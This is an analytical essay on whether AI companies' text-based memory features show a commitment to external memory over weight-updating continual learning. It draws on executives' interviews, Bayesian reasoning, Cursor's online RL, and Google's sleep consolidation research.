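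In January 2026, according to Transformer, several companies offered context windows (the most text a model can take in at once) of one to two million tokens. Six months of text was about ten to twenty times too long to fit, and eight months of screenshots was thousands of times too long. Epoch AI estimates that context windows grow thirtyfold a year. At that rate, the text would fit within a year and the screenshots within three.

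But the largest context windows had grown much more slowly than that. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model, could already take in about two million tokens. Google DeepMind had a version that could take in ten million, but Epoch AI says the company held it back because of its cost.

A model may also use a long context badly. Epoch AI gives the example of Vending-Bench, a test in which a model runs a simulated vending-machine business. Some models of Gemini 2.5 Pro's generation went off course and lost large sums well before their context windows were full. Newer models may do better, but the bet requires them to stay reliable as they accumulate months of experience.

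### What Amodei and Douglas have said

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has come closer than Altman to endorsing this bet. In a July 2025 interview with the Big Technology podcast (transcribed by The Singju Post), he saw no reason a context could not hold 100 million words, roughly what a person hears in a lifetime. He said the obstacle was the computing needed to run such a model. He thought contexts of that length would fill many, but not all, of the gaps left by the lack of continual learning. In the same answer, he described methods that update the weights, in which a model learns within one episode of work and then across many.

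He was more explicit in February 2026, when Patel pressed him in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* on how AI would learn on the job. Amodei said that learning within a context was like human learning at work, but "a little weaker and a little short term". He noted that a person would need days or weeks to read a million words. He thought that learning within a context, combined with the broad skills from training, "may just be enough" for what he calls a country of geniuses in a data centre, though he said he did not know for sure.

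Amodei's best example was programming. A new engineer might spend six months getting to know a company's code, whereas Claude reads the code into its context and starts work. He said that unfamiliarity with the code was not among the main complaints he heard about Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Patel objected that programming is a special case because the code already serves as an external memory. This limits the example, since a video editor's sense of what an audience likes may not be written down anywhere, and someone, or the model itself, would have to write it down first.

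They also disagreed about why models get worse as contexts grow. Amodei called this an engineering problem. If a company trains a model on short contexts and then sells it with a longer one, the model performs worse at lengths it has not practised. Longer contexts also take up more memory, because the chips that run the model have to store intermediate results for every token. Patel later argued from the first explanation that if practice on short tasks does not prepare a model for long ones, it may not prepare it for running a business either. Amodei's explanation suggests training on longer contexts as a remedy, but it gives little support to the hope that models will become good at long jobs by practising only short ones.

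Some readers have taken Amodei to be rejecting continual learning altogether. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, summed up Amodei's position as "we don't need it" and agreed. Mowshowitz asked what would happen to a model's learning when its developer replaces the model every couple of months. Notes avoid this problem because the next model can read them. Mowshowitz was willing to bet that Claude Opus 4.6, given copious notes and as much human attention as a new video editor gets in six months, could do most of the editor's job.

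This summary leaves out half of Amodei's answer. He also told Patel that Anthropic was working on continual learning, by which he meant a single model learning on the job, and that there was a good chance of solving it within a year or two. Longer contexts were one idea among several. Anthropic is pursuing continual learning even though its chief executive thinks the company could probably manage without it, which suggests that it has not settled on text.

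Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, was more explicit that the question was open. In May 2025 he told Patel that assistants had "text-based memory", which records what a user wants and puts it in the prompt. He did not know whether this would be enough, or whether developers would need to update the weights for each use or combine the two methods. "So far, we've only explored the first," he said. On this account, the companies had tried text first without weighing it against updating the weights.

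Douglas also said that the other route, updating the model's weights, is difficult because ordinary use produces misleading feedback. When Claude writes code that is 90% right, he sometimes closes the suggestion and copies out the part he wants. A system that adjusted its weights in response might count a nearly perfect answer as a failure. Despite this difficulty, he later predicted that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026, as Transformer reported. He did not specify a method, but the forecast suggests he did not think the existing memory features had already solved the problem.

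Google's position is clearest from its research. Transformer describes Titans, a design that Google Research first published in December 2024, in which a small memory module updates its own weights whenever something surprising happens, while the main model stays frozen. In November 2025, Google followed it with Nested Learning, a brain-inspired approach to the same problem. It has also published the "sleep" method of consolidation that Search Engine Journal described. Google may not plan to sell any of these methods, but the three projects suggest that its researchers have not settled on external memory.

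### A learning loop made of text

The argument also does not depend on forecasts, because ChatGPT already uses the learning loop that Khemani describes, in which a running profile shapes conversations and changes in response to them.

Suppose the vegetarian user asks for lunch ideas. The assistant suggests lentil soup based on her profile, and she replies that she now eats fish. Once her profile is updated, the assistant can suggest tuna the following week. In the notation of *Continual Learning Exam*, *s* has changed and θ has not, which counts as continual learning in the broad sense. If this is right, the developers do not need a breakthrough for their assistants to learn after release.

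Khemani's account also shows that some failures commonly blamed on stored notes come from missing information. ChatGPT had no record that he had chosen Thailand over Turkey, because he and his partner decided in person. Updating the model's weights by training on all his chats would not have helped either, since none of them mentioned the decision.

The loop can preserve mistakes as well as knowledge. If the profile wrongly records a visit to Turkey, later conversations start from that error, and it may survive each revision until something contradicts it. The argument also establishes less about the companies' plans than about their products, because a profile that works as a learning loop today could be a developer's whole plan or only its first stage.

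### Learning through better notes

The online essay *Prosaic Continual Learning* makes the fullest case that text will be enough. It assumes that no breakthrough in updating weights ever arrives. In that scenario, a model that finishes a task writes short memories that stay in its context from then on, such as a company's preference for German. It also writes detailed documentation of what it did and learned, which it can look up later.

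Programmers already work this way with Claude, but the results are uneven. The essay blames the models' lack of skill at a hard task. To write a useful note, a model has to work out which parts of what it knows come from its present context, and so will be missing next time, and then express them in as few words as possible. Models have also tended to bring up notes where they don't belong. The essay's author expects both problems to shrink as models improve, and proposes a way to train for it:

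1. A model completes a task and writes its notes.
2. A fresh copy receives the notes and attempts further tasks. About 89% of these resemble the original, 10% are unrelated and 1% are identical to it.
3. The training rewards good performance across all the tasks and penalises long notes.

The unrelated tasks are meant to teach the model when to ignore its notes. The essay's author had not tested the scheme, but OpenAI uses a similar scoring step in one of its memory evaluations, where a model has to recall facts about a user and earns a reward for using them correctly.

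The essay also estimates how long such notes could accumulate. A model with a context of one million tokens might reserve half of it for the current task. If it did ten tasks a day and wrote 1,000 tokens of memories after each, the notes would fill the other half in 50 days. By then the developer might have released a new model, which would inherit the notes and compress them. If the model wrote only 1,000 tokens a day, the space would last 500 days. The author made up these figures as illustrations, and they exclude the documentation, which stays outside the context until the model needs it.

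*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* offers an analogy for the same view. Engineers built aeroplanes without copying how birds flap their wings, and developers might likewise get the benefits of human learning without copying how the brain stores what it learns. People disagree about whether notes can pass on skills and not just facts. Patel objects in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* that no number of written notes would enable a beginner to play the saxophone well at the first attempt.

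Even *Prosaic Continual Learning* proposes changing the weights, by training the model to write and use notes better. The paper also accepts that real gains in intelligence would come only with each new model. It adds that if the interval between releases shrank from 50 days to a day or an hour, the process would be functionally identical to continual learning. One reader pointed out that notes published on the web may end up in the training data of later models and so enter their weights. A developer could therefore keep every user's memories permanently as text and still rely on new weights for whatever the text cannot supply.

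## The view that the features show only a choice about personalisation

On a narrower reading, the memory features show only how the companies chose to personalise their assistants. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google needed a way for their assistants to remember things about users, and they chose text. They may have chosen a different way for their models to get better at programming or accounting after release, or they may not have chosen one. Similarly, a hotel might keep its guests' preferences on cards and train its receptionists by having them work beside experienced colleagues, and nobody would guess the training method from the cards.

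### Knowing a user and knowing a job

Suppose the vegetarian user also asks her assistant to prepare her firm's monthly accounts. The assistant needs some facts about the firm, such as the month its financial year ends, each of which fits in a line of text. It also has to notice when someone has entered the same invoice twice under different dates. If it got better at this with practice, it would have gained a skill that would help with any firm's accounts.

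Researchers who test memory systems make a similar distinction. *Evo-Memory* (2025), a benchmark for AI agents, separates "conversational recall" from "experience reuse". If a model has solved 2x² + 3x − 1 = 0, recall means retrieving the solutions when someone asks for them again, while experience reuse means remembering that the quadratic formula worked, which also helps with other quadratic equations. *Beyond Memory Construction* (2026) similarly separates factual memory, which preserves small details about a user across long, tangled conversations, from experiential memory, which keeps an agent's past successes and failures so that it can plan better.

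Because personal facts and skills are different, a company could find text good enough for personal facts and still be undecided about skills. Skills don't necessarily require weight updates, since some experimental agents also store their experience outside the weights.

OpenAI's own tests of ChatGPT's memory are about personal facts. OpenAI checks whether ChatGPT carries useful context into later chats, follows the user's preferences and stays current. In one example, an underwater photographer asks what to buy for automatic flash control. Without memory, ChatGPT gives a general checklist and leaves the photographer to work out which parts are compatible. With memory, it recommends a trigger that fits the photographer's camera housing and flash. The memory gives ChatGPT a record of this person's equipment but doesn't make it any better at underwater photography.

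None of these tests measures whether ChatGPT does a job better the tenth time than the first. *Continual Learning Exam* comes closer, because it scores the results of professional tasks and lets each system determine what to keep from earlier ones. OpenAI may run similar tests privately, but it did not mention any when it explained what "good memory" means in ChatGPT.

Personal facts and skills also place different demands on a system. A user's diet concerns one person, must be recorded exactly and could change tomorrow. The ability to spot a duplicate invoice is useful to thousands of firms and will still be useful next year. Even leaving aside cost and users' wish to delete things, a company could sensibly keep the diet in a note and train the accounting skill into the weights of the model everyone uses.

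Jessy Lin and Dan Biderman, the founders of the start-up Engram, reject a sharp division between facts and skills. In Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, Lin argued that a model needs basic facts at hand to take the next step in its reasoning, and that models stripped of facts behave unnaturally. She thinks training methods work the same way whether they are used to teach a fact or a skill. Biderman would still keep some things outside the weights, such as a hotel room number from a year ago.

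Lin's point is about what training can do, and a company could still treat the two differently in its products. Biderman's example is a bigger problem for the narrow reading, because he sorts information by how long it stays useful. By that standard, a lifelong vegetarian's diet might belong in the weights and a temporary office procedure in a note. Facts and skills also overlap. OpenAI's job advertisement *Product Manager, Personalization* includes "workflows" among the things ChatGPT should remember. How a user likes her accounts laid out is a fact about her, but knowing it is also part of doing the job well.

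### Product teams and research teams

Different people may also make the two choices. Biderman said that all the leading laboratories are thinking about memory and continual learning, but that it is "more of a product kind of effort right now". In his view, most of their money and talent goes into building one general model that is extremely good at programming and mathematics. Lin described researchers who train a model and "throw it over the fence" to a product team, which builds features by writing prompts and managing the context. Such a team could not change the model's weights, so it would build memory out of text whatever the researchers were planning.

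Engram has a commercial interest in this account. It trains adapters on individual teams' documents and conversations, and is working with Notion, Microsoft and the legal AI company Harvey. Its founders benefit if customers believe the large laboratories are neglecting the problem.

The laboratories' job advertisements only partly support the founders. OpenAI's Memory & Personalization team is hiring a product manager to work with researchers and engineers. But a research team in OpenAI's consumer devices group also works on long-term memory. *Research Engineer/Scientist* advertises a post on that team developing post-training, the further training that shapes a model's behaviour after it has learned from large amounts of text. The new employee would use human feedback to make models more adaptive and personal.

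Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, treats personalisation as research too. Its job post *Research Scientist, Gemini Personal Intelligence* involves developing post-training techniques for personalisation. The laboratory recruits separately for continual learning. *Research Scientist, Memory, Reasoning and Continual Learning, DeepMind* (2026) covers both catastrophic forgetting and retrieval, so the same researcher might work on both routes. *Research Engineer, Continual Learning, DeepMind* involves running research methods with large amounts of computing power.

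The division is harder to see at Anthropic, which has advertised for a team that works on memory, planning and Agent Skills (written instructions that Claude loads for particular tasks). Anthropic expects the team to solve problems "at whatever level is needed", including by fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights.

Memory is therefore more than a product effort at all three companies. They may not plan to put users' details into weights, since post-training could instead teach the model that everyone uses to make better use of notes. But Google's advertisements suggest that it has one group personalising Gemini and others studying how models can learn without forgetting. If so, the first group's design is a poor guide to what the other groups will recommend.

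### A feature that either plan would produce

A company that intended its assistant to learn by updating its weights would probably still release a text memory while it worked on a reliable method. Even with such a method, the assistant would need some way to use a fact from a morning chat that same afternoon, before the next round of training.

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, has combined the two. In June 2025, according to its *1.0 · Changelog*, it introduced a test version of Memories, which saved facts from a user's conversations separately for each project. By September it was also making several updates a day to the weights of Tab, the model that suggests a programmer's next edit.

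Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains the method with a simplified example. The model earns 0.75 points when the programmer accepts a suggestion, loses 0.25 when the programmer rejects it, and gets nothing if it stays silent. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average score for making a suggestion is:

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The expected reward for a suggestion is positive only when the chance that the user accepts it is above 25%, so training teaches the model to make no suggestion when the chance is lower. Cursor took 1.5 to 2 hours to release each new set of weights and collect the data for the next. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher.

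Cursor trained the skill of knowing when to stay silent into weights that all its users shared, and kept facts about an individual's project outside those weights. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how by March 2026 Cursor was using a similar method on its programming agent, Composer, and could release an improved version every five hours.

Cursor's Tab handled over 400 million requests a day, and users either accepted or rejected each suggestion. A general assistant rarely gets such clear feedback. Still, Cursor's example shows that a company can update its model's weights every few hours and also see a use for stored notes.

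How much, then, should the existence of ChatGPT's memory change anyone's mind about OpenAI's plans? A likelihood ratio gives a way to work this out. It is how probable an observation is if one hypothesis is true, divided by how probable it is if the rival is true. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, then gives:

odds after the observation = odds before it × likelihood ratio

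Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a developer has committed itself to external memory, and that a committed developer would release a text memory feature with 95% probability and any other developer with 85% probability. These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured them. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.85, or about 1.12. Seeing the feature released therefore moves the odds of commitment from even to about 1.12 to 1, which raises the person's estimate from 50% to about 53%.

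The feature alone would raise that belief to 90% only if a developer without the commitment had about an 11% chance of releasing it. That is hard to believe of companies whose main competitors all offer one. On the original figures, the absence of a memory feature would have been more informative. Belief in commitment would have fallen to 25%, because a committed developer had a 5% chance of not releasing one, compared with 15% for any other developer.

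OpenAI has rebuilt ChatGPT's memory more than once and kept it outside the weights each time. This is better evidence than the launch, because a company waiting for a way to update weights might leave its temporary solution alone. If a committed developer has a 90% chance of rebuilding memory this way and any other developer has a 60% chance, the ratio is 1.5. Multiplying this by the launch's ratio gives odds of about 1.68 to 1, which raises belief to about 63%.

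The multiplication is correct only if the 90% and 60% apply to developers that have already released a memory feature. If they apply to all developers, the probability of rebuilding already includes the probability of launching, because a company can only rebuild a feature it has launched. Multiplying by both percentages would then count the launch twice, and the correct result would be 60%.

The launch can also lead a company to rebuild the feature, whatever its plans for its weights. Once hundreds of millions of people use the feature, many of them run into outdated notes, and the company has to improve it. If this raises an uncommitted developer's chance of rebuilding from 60% to 75%, the two observations together bring belief to only 57%. Using the ratio of 1.5 once each for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would also overstate belief, bringing it to 77%, because the three companies did not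 choose independently.

A person's starting belief affects the result more than either observation does. The figures that raised 50% to 63% would raise a starting belief of 20% to about 30%, and one of 80% to about 87%. The calculation slightly supports the view that a developer has committed itself to external memory, but most of the evidence for that view has to come from elsewhere, such as Altman's remarks about a model that never retrains.

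### Whether investment creates a commitment

Defenders of the commitment view can reply that a company's original intentions matter less than what it has since built. OpenAI has worked on ChatGPT's memory for more than two years. Before the June 2026 rebuild, it cut the computing needed to provide dreaming to free users to about a fifth, and it now calls the system "a shared memory foundation for all users". Its staff know how to run and extend this system, and its users expect ChatGPT to remember them, which makes a different approach harder to adopt. A company could therefore become committed to external memory without ever choosing it as the way its models should learn.

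If this is right, companies should find it hard to abandon memory features once people depend on them, but Cursor's experience suggests otherwise. In November 2025, a user complained in the forum thread *Are my memories gone?* (2025) that an update had removed their Memories and that Cursor was unusable without them. Cursor staff replied that the company had removed the feature intentionally and that users could export their memories into Rules, the editor's standing instructions. In a later thread, *Memory tool dissapeared*, however, staff told another user that the feature still existed and that only the interface for managing it had changed. On either account, within six months of launching Memories, Cursor had taken away something that users relied on.

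Mistral, a French AI company, is also retiring a memory feature. According to Mistral's *Memories*, the feature belongs to an older chat product that the company is phasing out, and some business customers have six months to migrate. The feature's replacement, Knowledge, stores a broader range of information.

Cursor and Mistral had invested far less than OpenAI, and Cursor's Memories began as a test version. But OpenAI has also moved away from its original saved list, and Anthropic replaced Claude's daily summary after ten months. Investment has not kept these companies from changing their designs. It may have discouraged them from abandoning external memory altogether, since Cursor directed users to written rules, Mistral to another store, and OpenAI and Anthropic to new forms of text memory. Users now expect an assistant to remember them, and the companies use external memory to meet that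 expectation.

This is a real commitment, but it concerns personal facts. A user who expects ChatGPT to remember her diet has no reason to care whether it learned accounting from notes or from training. The systems that store her diet also don't prevent OpenAI from updating the weights that all users share. Cursor updated Tab this way while it offered Memories. The investment also adds little to the earlier calculation, because much of it is the rebuilding that already raised belief from 53% to 63%.

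The reply would be stronger if companies built up a lot of written know-how and customers came to depend on it for work. A firm that had spent two years writing and correcting instructions for its accounts would want the next model to use them. Anthropic's Agent Skills are an example of this kind of know-how, and they are better evidence about how Claude will learn a job than a note about someone's diet.

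## The view that stored memories are a step towards updating the weights

If the vegetarian user's firm adds a note each time Claude makes a mistake in its accounts, it may have hundreds of pages within a few years, and Claude will have to find and reread the relevant ones every month. A human accountant would no longer need most of them by then. Some researchers expect developers to solve this problem by moving the contents of the notes into the weights.

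Some people who hold this view see external memory as a stopgap that developers will drop once weight updates become reliable. Others think text will remain the best way to store new or changeable information, while training gradually adds whatever stays useful to the weights. Either way, a company would start with memory features much like today's.

### Why a growing store might not be enough

Patel thinks that what a model learns on the job must eventually be stored in its weights. If a model keeps its experience in context, the memory it needs grows with everything it learns and everyone it learns from. He also considers a complete record a poor form of knowledge, and likens a model's grasp of its context to the memory of the rare people who can recall random tables of numbers years later. Most people compress what they learn, and he believes this helps them generalise. An accountant,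 for example, forgets most of the invoices she has checked but gets better at spotting a duplicate.

The objection about size applies more to Altman's trillion-token ideal than to the current products. Khemani's ChatGPT profile was only about 4,000 tokens, and search loads only what seems relevant. Text can also compress many cases into one line, such as "check for the same invoice under two dates". Patel's argument therefore depends on whether training picks up general patterns that a written summary would miss.

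He adds that people have no separate store that grows as they learn. But as Transformer explains, the hippocampus records new memories quickly and keeps them fairly separate, while the neocortex changes gradually, much like an artificial neural network in training. If the brain is a guide, it suggests combining a fast store with slow consolidation.

Patel also thinks the laboratories are wasting their best data. He estimates that 30–50% of a laboratory's computing goes to serving users and does almost nothing to improve the model. This is somewhat overstated, since OpenAI trains later models on some conversations. But a model encounters a company's real work, and the mistakes it tends to make there, only when it is in use. A developer can have a thousand copies of a model attempt the same programming exercise but can't rerun a court case or an election, so a model would have to learn such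 work from a small amount of experience. Patel thinks that experience is lost unless it reaches the weights.

The AI researcher Jack Morris makes a more technical case in *Stuffing Context is not Memory, Updating Weights is* (2025). He reports that an open model with 8 billion weights, running on one Nvidia chip, can produce 10,000 tokens a second with 1,000 tokens of context per user, but only 130 a second with 128,000. One reason for the slowdown is that standard models compare each token with all the tokens in the context, so 4 tokens need 16 comparisons and 12 tokens need 144.

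Morris also cites tests by the database company Chroma in which the performance of 2025 models dropped sharply once irrelevant text brought the input to around 10,000 tokens. Retrieval keeps the context short, but it can miss an answer that is implied by a whole collection of documents but not stated in any single passage. Morris acknowledges that it is hard to build convincing tests that ordinary retrieval can't pass, so it is unclear how much this weakness matters in practice.

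Morris's own experiment shows that training on the documents is not a simple solution. His team trained a model on a financial report from the manufacturer 3M until it had memorised the text. When they asked for a poem about 3M in 2025, it replied "The passage of a passage is a poem" and stopped. Morris proposes generating many different texts that restate and connect the facts, then training on those. The results of O'Neill and colleagues' experiment also supported using varied examples.

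Lack of space is probably not the main obstacle to storing one user's memories in the weights. Morris and his collaborators estimated that models like GPT can memorise about 3.6 bits per weight. If that rate also held for an adapter with ten million weights, the adapter could store about 4.5 megabytes, hundreds of times as much as Khemani's profile.

### A model for each team

Engram, the start-up founded by Lin and Biderman, is trying to build a business on this idea without giving up external memory. Biderman told Sequoia Capital that people should never throw away their sticky notes, but that they also return to work the next day with a new intuition about how to do things, and he wants a model to have both the notes and the intuition.

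Engram turns a team's documents and conversations into training examples for the team's adapter, and keeps updating the adapter as the team works. The model can still use search and other tools for anything the adapter does not contain. Biderman thinks the hard part is deciding what belongs inside the model and what can stay outside. Facts that change often are difficult to keep in weights.

He claims that this can cut a model's token use to a hundredth, because the model no longer has to reread the same documents or receive a huge set of instructions. In his most extreme example, Engram's model uses 100 tokens to answer a question that would take the best general models 100,000. These figures come from a company that sells the method, and they count only the tokens used in answering, not the computing used for training.

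Lin explained that a single shared model would not work because much of what a team wants its model to learn is private, and some of it conflicts with what other teams want. If two firms want their accounts laid out in opposite ways, a shared model can't use both layouts by default. Engram's approach needs direct access to a model's weights, so it is easiest to use with open models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have that access to their own models, so they could train adapters like these without a partner.

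### Google's sleep framework

Google has published a detailed design for moving recent information into a model's weights. The work began with Titans, which has a memory module that updates itself. *Introducing Nested Learning* (Behrouz and Mirrokni, 2025) extended this to a chain of memory blocks that update at different speeds, tested in a model called Hope. *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) then added a schedule for moving information from the faster blocks to the slower ones.

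The paper appeared in June 2026, and Google Research's *The sleep framework* presented it to a wider audience on 27 October. The method alternates between a "wake" phase, in which the model takes in new information, and a "sleep" phase, in which it stops doing so and reorganises what it has:

1. During the wake phase, the model holds the current text in its context, and its fast memory blocks adjust their weights as input arrives. One block might update every 1,000 steps and the next every 10,000.
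2. When a fast block is due for an update, the model enters the sleep phase. Software calculates the update but does not apply it yet, because doing so could overwrite what the block has learned.
3. The slower block gains a new "expert", a small set of weights that the model can use for some inputs and ignore for others.
4. The model in its old state acts as a teacher. The student is a version with the fast block's update and the new expert. Training adjusts only the new expert, so that the student gives the same answers as the teacher.
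5. Software applies the update and clears the fast block's own temporary experts, which makes room for new information. The new expert in the slower block stays.
6. In a stage called dreaming, the model writes practice texts about the new material. It also activates some experts at random, to mix in knowledge from unrelated subjects. Software selects the most promising texts and fine-tunes a separate copy of the model on each one. The model then learns to write more texts like those that improved a copy's score.

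Training in step 4 does not change the older weights, which protects existing knowledge. However, the number of new experts is limited. In practice, the developer includes the spare weights from the start and keeps them switched off until a sleep phase uses them.

The dreaming stage builds on an earlier method called SEAL. MIT EECS's *Teaching large language models how to absorb new knowledge* explains that a model using SEAL generates its own training data from new information and works out how best to learn from it. Behrouz and colleagues compared the two methods by giving a model passages of text to learn, then asking it questions about them when it could no longer see the text. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

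| Method | After one passage | After 200 passages |
|---|---:|---:|
| No training on the passages | 31.9 | 31.9 |
| Fine-tuning without dreaming | 33.4 | 32.0 |
| SEAL | 46.7 | 43.2 |
| Sleep without dreaming | 35.7 | 36.2 |
| Full sleep method | 48.9 | 46.2 |

The full method beat SEAL by only two or three percentage points. Removing dreaming lowered its score by 13.2 points after one passage and by 10 points after 200. Most of the improvement therefore came from the practice texts the model wrote for itself, which fits Morris's advice about varied training material. The model still got more than half of the questions wrong.

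The new experts matter more for keeping old knowledge. Behrouz and colleagues tested this retention without the dreaming stage by having models learn to translate Manchu and Kalamang, two languages absent from their original training. A standard model given the two languages one after the other in its context lost most of what it had gained. A version of Hope with three consolidation stages did almost as well as when it learned each language separately. Ordinary fine-tuning caused severe forgetting of at least one language.

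In another test, models with about 3 billion and 8 billion weights had to sort texts into categories that arrived in stages. Hope with consolidation did better than Hope without it. The version with consolidation also beat a method that limits changes to important weights, a method that relies on a separate external learner, and in-context learning.

Some of the paper's other results are less impressive than they look. After extra training for one benchmark, Hope answered almost perfectly when the relevant facts were scattered through 10 million tokens, but it did much worse without that training. GPT-4, which had not trained for the benchmark, failed beyond 128,000 to 256,000 tokens. On eight visual puzzles with five attempts each, the sleep method succeeded 32 times (80%) and SEAL 29 times (72.5%), a difference of only three attempts.

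The method also improved mathematical reasoning. It raised the score of Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, from 73.8% to 79.2% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. The next-best method reached 76.6%. On the 2025 competition, the improvement was less than one point. Each training step took about four times as much computing as ordinary fine-tuning, but fine-tuning needed 3.6 to 4.8 times as long to reach the same mathematics scores.

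None of these experiments used a person's stored memories. As Search Engine Journal points out, the new facts came from documents, so the results do not show that a model could learn reliably from its users' chats.

### Memories as training material

A memory store could supply the training data for this kind of consolidation. OpenAI has said it may train on memories stored by ChatGPT. But none of the three companies has disclosed a plan to move each user's memories into weights, so this is only a possibility.

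Suppose that by September, the user's store contains three dated entries: she is vegetarian, she was going to Singapore in July, and one of her firm's suppliers sends every invoice twice. The dates show that the trip is over, so the product leaves that entry out of the training. The method from *Cortex* could train an adapter until the model answers questions about the other two entries without having them in its prompt. The product tests the adapter and keeps both entries in the store until the adapter passes.

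Researchers have already built parts of this process. Behrouz and colleagues describe Online Experiential Learning, a method that extracts useful lessons from a deployed model's interactions, trains them into its weights and repeats the cycle. Another method, Skill-SD, summarises completed tasks as short written skills. The teacher model is given these skills during training, but the student model has to learn to work without them. Anthropic's Agent Skills could in principle be used in the same way.

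Accurate notes would matter even more in such a system, because a false fact is much harder to remove from weights than from text. Search Engine Journal uses the term "consolidation window" for the time before a fact enters the weights, when it is still easy to correct.

Anthropic has tested a way for Claude to correct its notes between sessions. It calls this dreaming, as OpenAI and Google call theirs, but Claude's version changes only text. Qubit's *Az Anthropic álmodni tanítja az AI-modelljeit, hogy kijavítsák a saját emlékeiket* (2026) describes an experiment with the video game Pokémon Red. Claude had noted that a building was east of a mountain when it was to the west. Claude believed it had already crossed the mountain, so it fell from the same ledge three times and walked back to the previous town. Between sessions, it compared its notes with the full record of the game and corrected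 the mistake. It then reached the city beyond the mountain in just under 2,000 steps.

РБК-Україна's *Claude навчився "спати", як людина* reports that the same process can organise a much larger collection. Over 128 idle periods, Claude turned 350,000 internal documents from Stainless, a software company, into a set of linked pages. Its accuracy on 25 difficult questions rose from 13% to 48%. In a separate test on documents about company mergers, Claude scored 87% with a similar set of pages and 73% with ordinary search.

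A tidy collection like this would be useful for later training, but the results also strengthen the case for staying with text, because Claude got much better at answering questions about a company without any change to its weights. A developer also wouldn't need a memory store to begin consolidation, because it already has the original chats, which may be better material for learning a skill. For example, a note that a supplier sends invoices twice leaves out the failed attempts and corrections that could teach the model how to find other duplicates. A well-kept store is therefore only weak evidence that a company intends to train on it.

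### From papers to products

Some writers on AI believe there is a "continual learning overhang". Today's models have absorbed vast amounts of knowledge in training and can work with hundreds of pages in their context, but they have no way to move what they learn from the context into their weights. If a developer gave them one, existing models could improve quickly without first becoming larger. The memories and work records that companies have accumulated would make the improvement bigger, since the models could learn from years of experience.

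This argument assumes that the methods will work in commercial models. *Google's Nested Learning aims to stop LLMs from catastrophic forgetting*, in The Decoder, reports that the original Hope models had between 340 million and 1.3 billion weights and only a small lead over rival designs. The roboticist Chris Paxton told Transformer that Hope was far from handling anything beyond "toy tasks". The largest model in the sleep paper had 8 billion weights, far fewer than the trillion or so that outsiders estimate for Gemini 3 Pro.

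Bing Liu, a computer scientist who wrote a textbook on continual learning, did not consider Nested Learning a breakthrough. He thought it probably made a model forget "a little bit less". People still had to prepare the training data, and it would be hard to tell which of several learning systems running together had caused an error. The sleep method partly addresses the data problem, because the model writes its own practice texts, but the researchers still chose the source material and the tests. Ali Behrouz, the lead author of both papers, said he doubted that Nested Learning alone would be enough.

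Even a method that works may never reach a product. Google published Titans almost two years ago and is not known to have put such a module into Gemini. Search Engine Journal reports that Google's post about the sleep framework does not mention a product, release date or Gemini model. But it also argues that Google often publishes a line of research and later ships parts of it. The papers are good evidence that some of Google's researchers want to update weights after release, but much weaker evidence of what the Gemini team will do.

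They reveal even less about OpenAI and Anthropic, but the idea is not confined to Google. A separate paper by Lee, McLeish and colleagues, also titled *Language Models Need Sleep*, has a model periodically move recent context into fast-changing weights and then clear the context. Any company can read these papers and try the methods. In August 2025, Anthropic's Amodei said there was some evidence that continual learning was easier than it seemed, Transformer reported. He may have had a different method in mind, perhaps one that keeps what it learns as text.

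Engram comes closest to selling a system that moves a team's stored knowledge into a model's weights. Cursor updates its model's weights often, but it uses users' reactions to the model's suggestions rather than their saved memories. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are not known to have announced a product that moves an individual's memories into a model's weights.

Even with a reliable way to update the weights, companies might choose to keep their users' memories as text. Gabe Goodhart of IBM argues that people trust AI models partly because their weights stay the same, so what worked yesterday should work today. A model that kept learning might behave differently for each user, with risks to security and consistency.

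## Whether cost and deletion explain the choice

There is some evidence that an adapter trained on the vegetarian user's chats might serve her better than any written profile. *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?* (Sui, Malla and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of personalising Llama-2-7B, a small model from 2023. A private adapter for each user beat retrieval from the user's history on five of six tasks, though one of those leads was tiny. In predicting how a particular person would tag films, the adapters were right 61.9% of the time and retrieval 55.2%. The gap may be smaller for newer models, which make better use of their context.

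A company that found the same gap in its own product might still keep using text, because separate weights for each user cost more to run and are harder to correct. In that case, its choice of text would be weak evidence of how its researchers think a model learns best.

### Why providers run everyone on the same weights

A language model writes one token at a time, and for each token the chips have to read the model's weights from memory. This takes about as long for one user as for a thousand, so providers process many users' requests in batches. Reiner Pope, who runs the chip start-up MatX, told Patel in 2026 that the cost can be a thousand times higher without batching.

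Pope also estimated how large a batch should be. The provider gains by adding requests until the arithmetic takes as long as reading the weights, which happens at roughly:

batch size = 300 × (all weights ÷ weights used for each token)

The 300 is the ratio of how fast the chips calculate to how fast they read memory, and it has stayed fairly stable over several generations. For a model that uses an eighth of its weights for each token, the formula gives 2,400 requests. A new batch starts about every 20 milliseconds, whether or not it is full, so users hardly notice the wait.

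Every request in a batch has to use the same weights. If the vegetarian user had a complete copy of the model with her diet trained into it, only her requests could use that copy. *Scute* (Walker and Baraniuk, 2026) points out that merging an adapter into the main weights has the same effect.

A company can keep most of the benefit by leaving the adapter separate. If x is the input to one layer of the model, W the shared weights and A and B the two small matrices of a user's adapter, the layer's output is:

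y = xW + xAB

The chips calculate xW for the whole batch at once, and only the much smaller xAB calculation differs between users. A text profile needs no second term because it is just more input.

### How much speed adapters give up

*LoRazor* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured the time per step for a batch of 256 requests as the number of different adapters rose from 8 to 128. The time increased from 21.9 to 48.8 milliseconds on a model with 3 billion weights, and from 35.7 to 80.0 milliseconds on one with 7 billion. If every request came from a different person with a private adapter, the batch would need 256 adapters and would probably be slower still.

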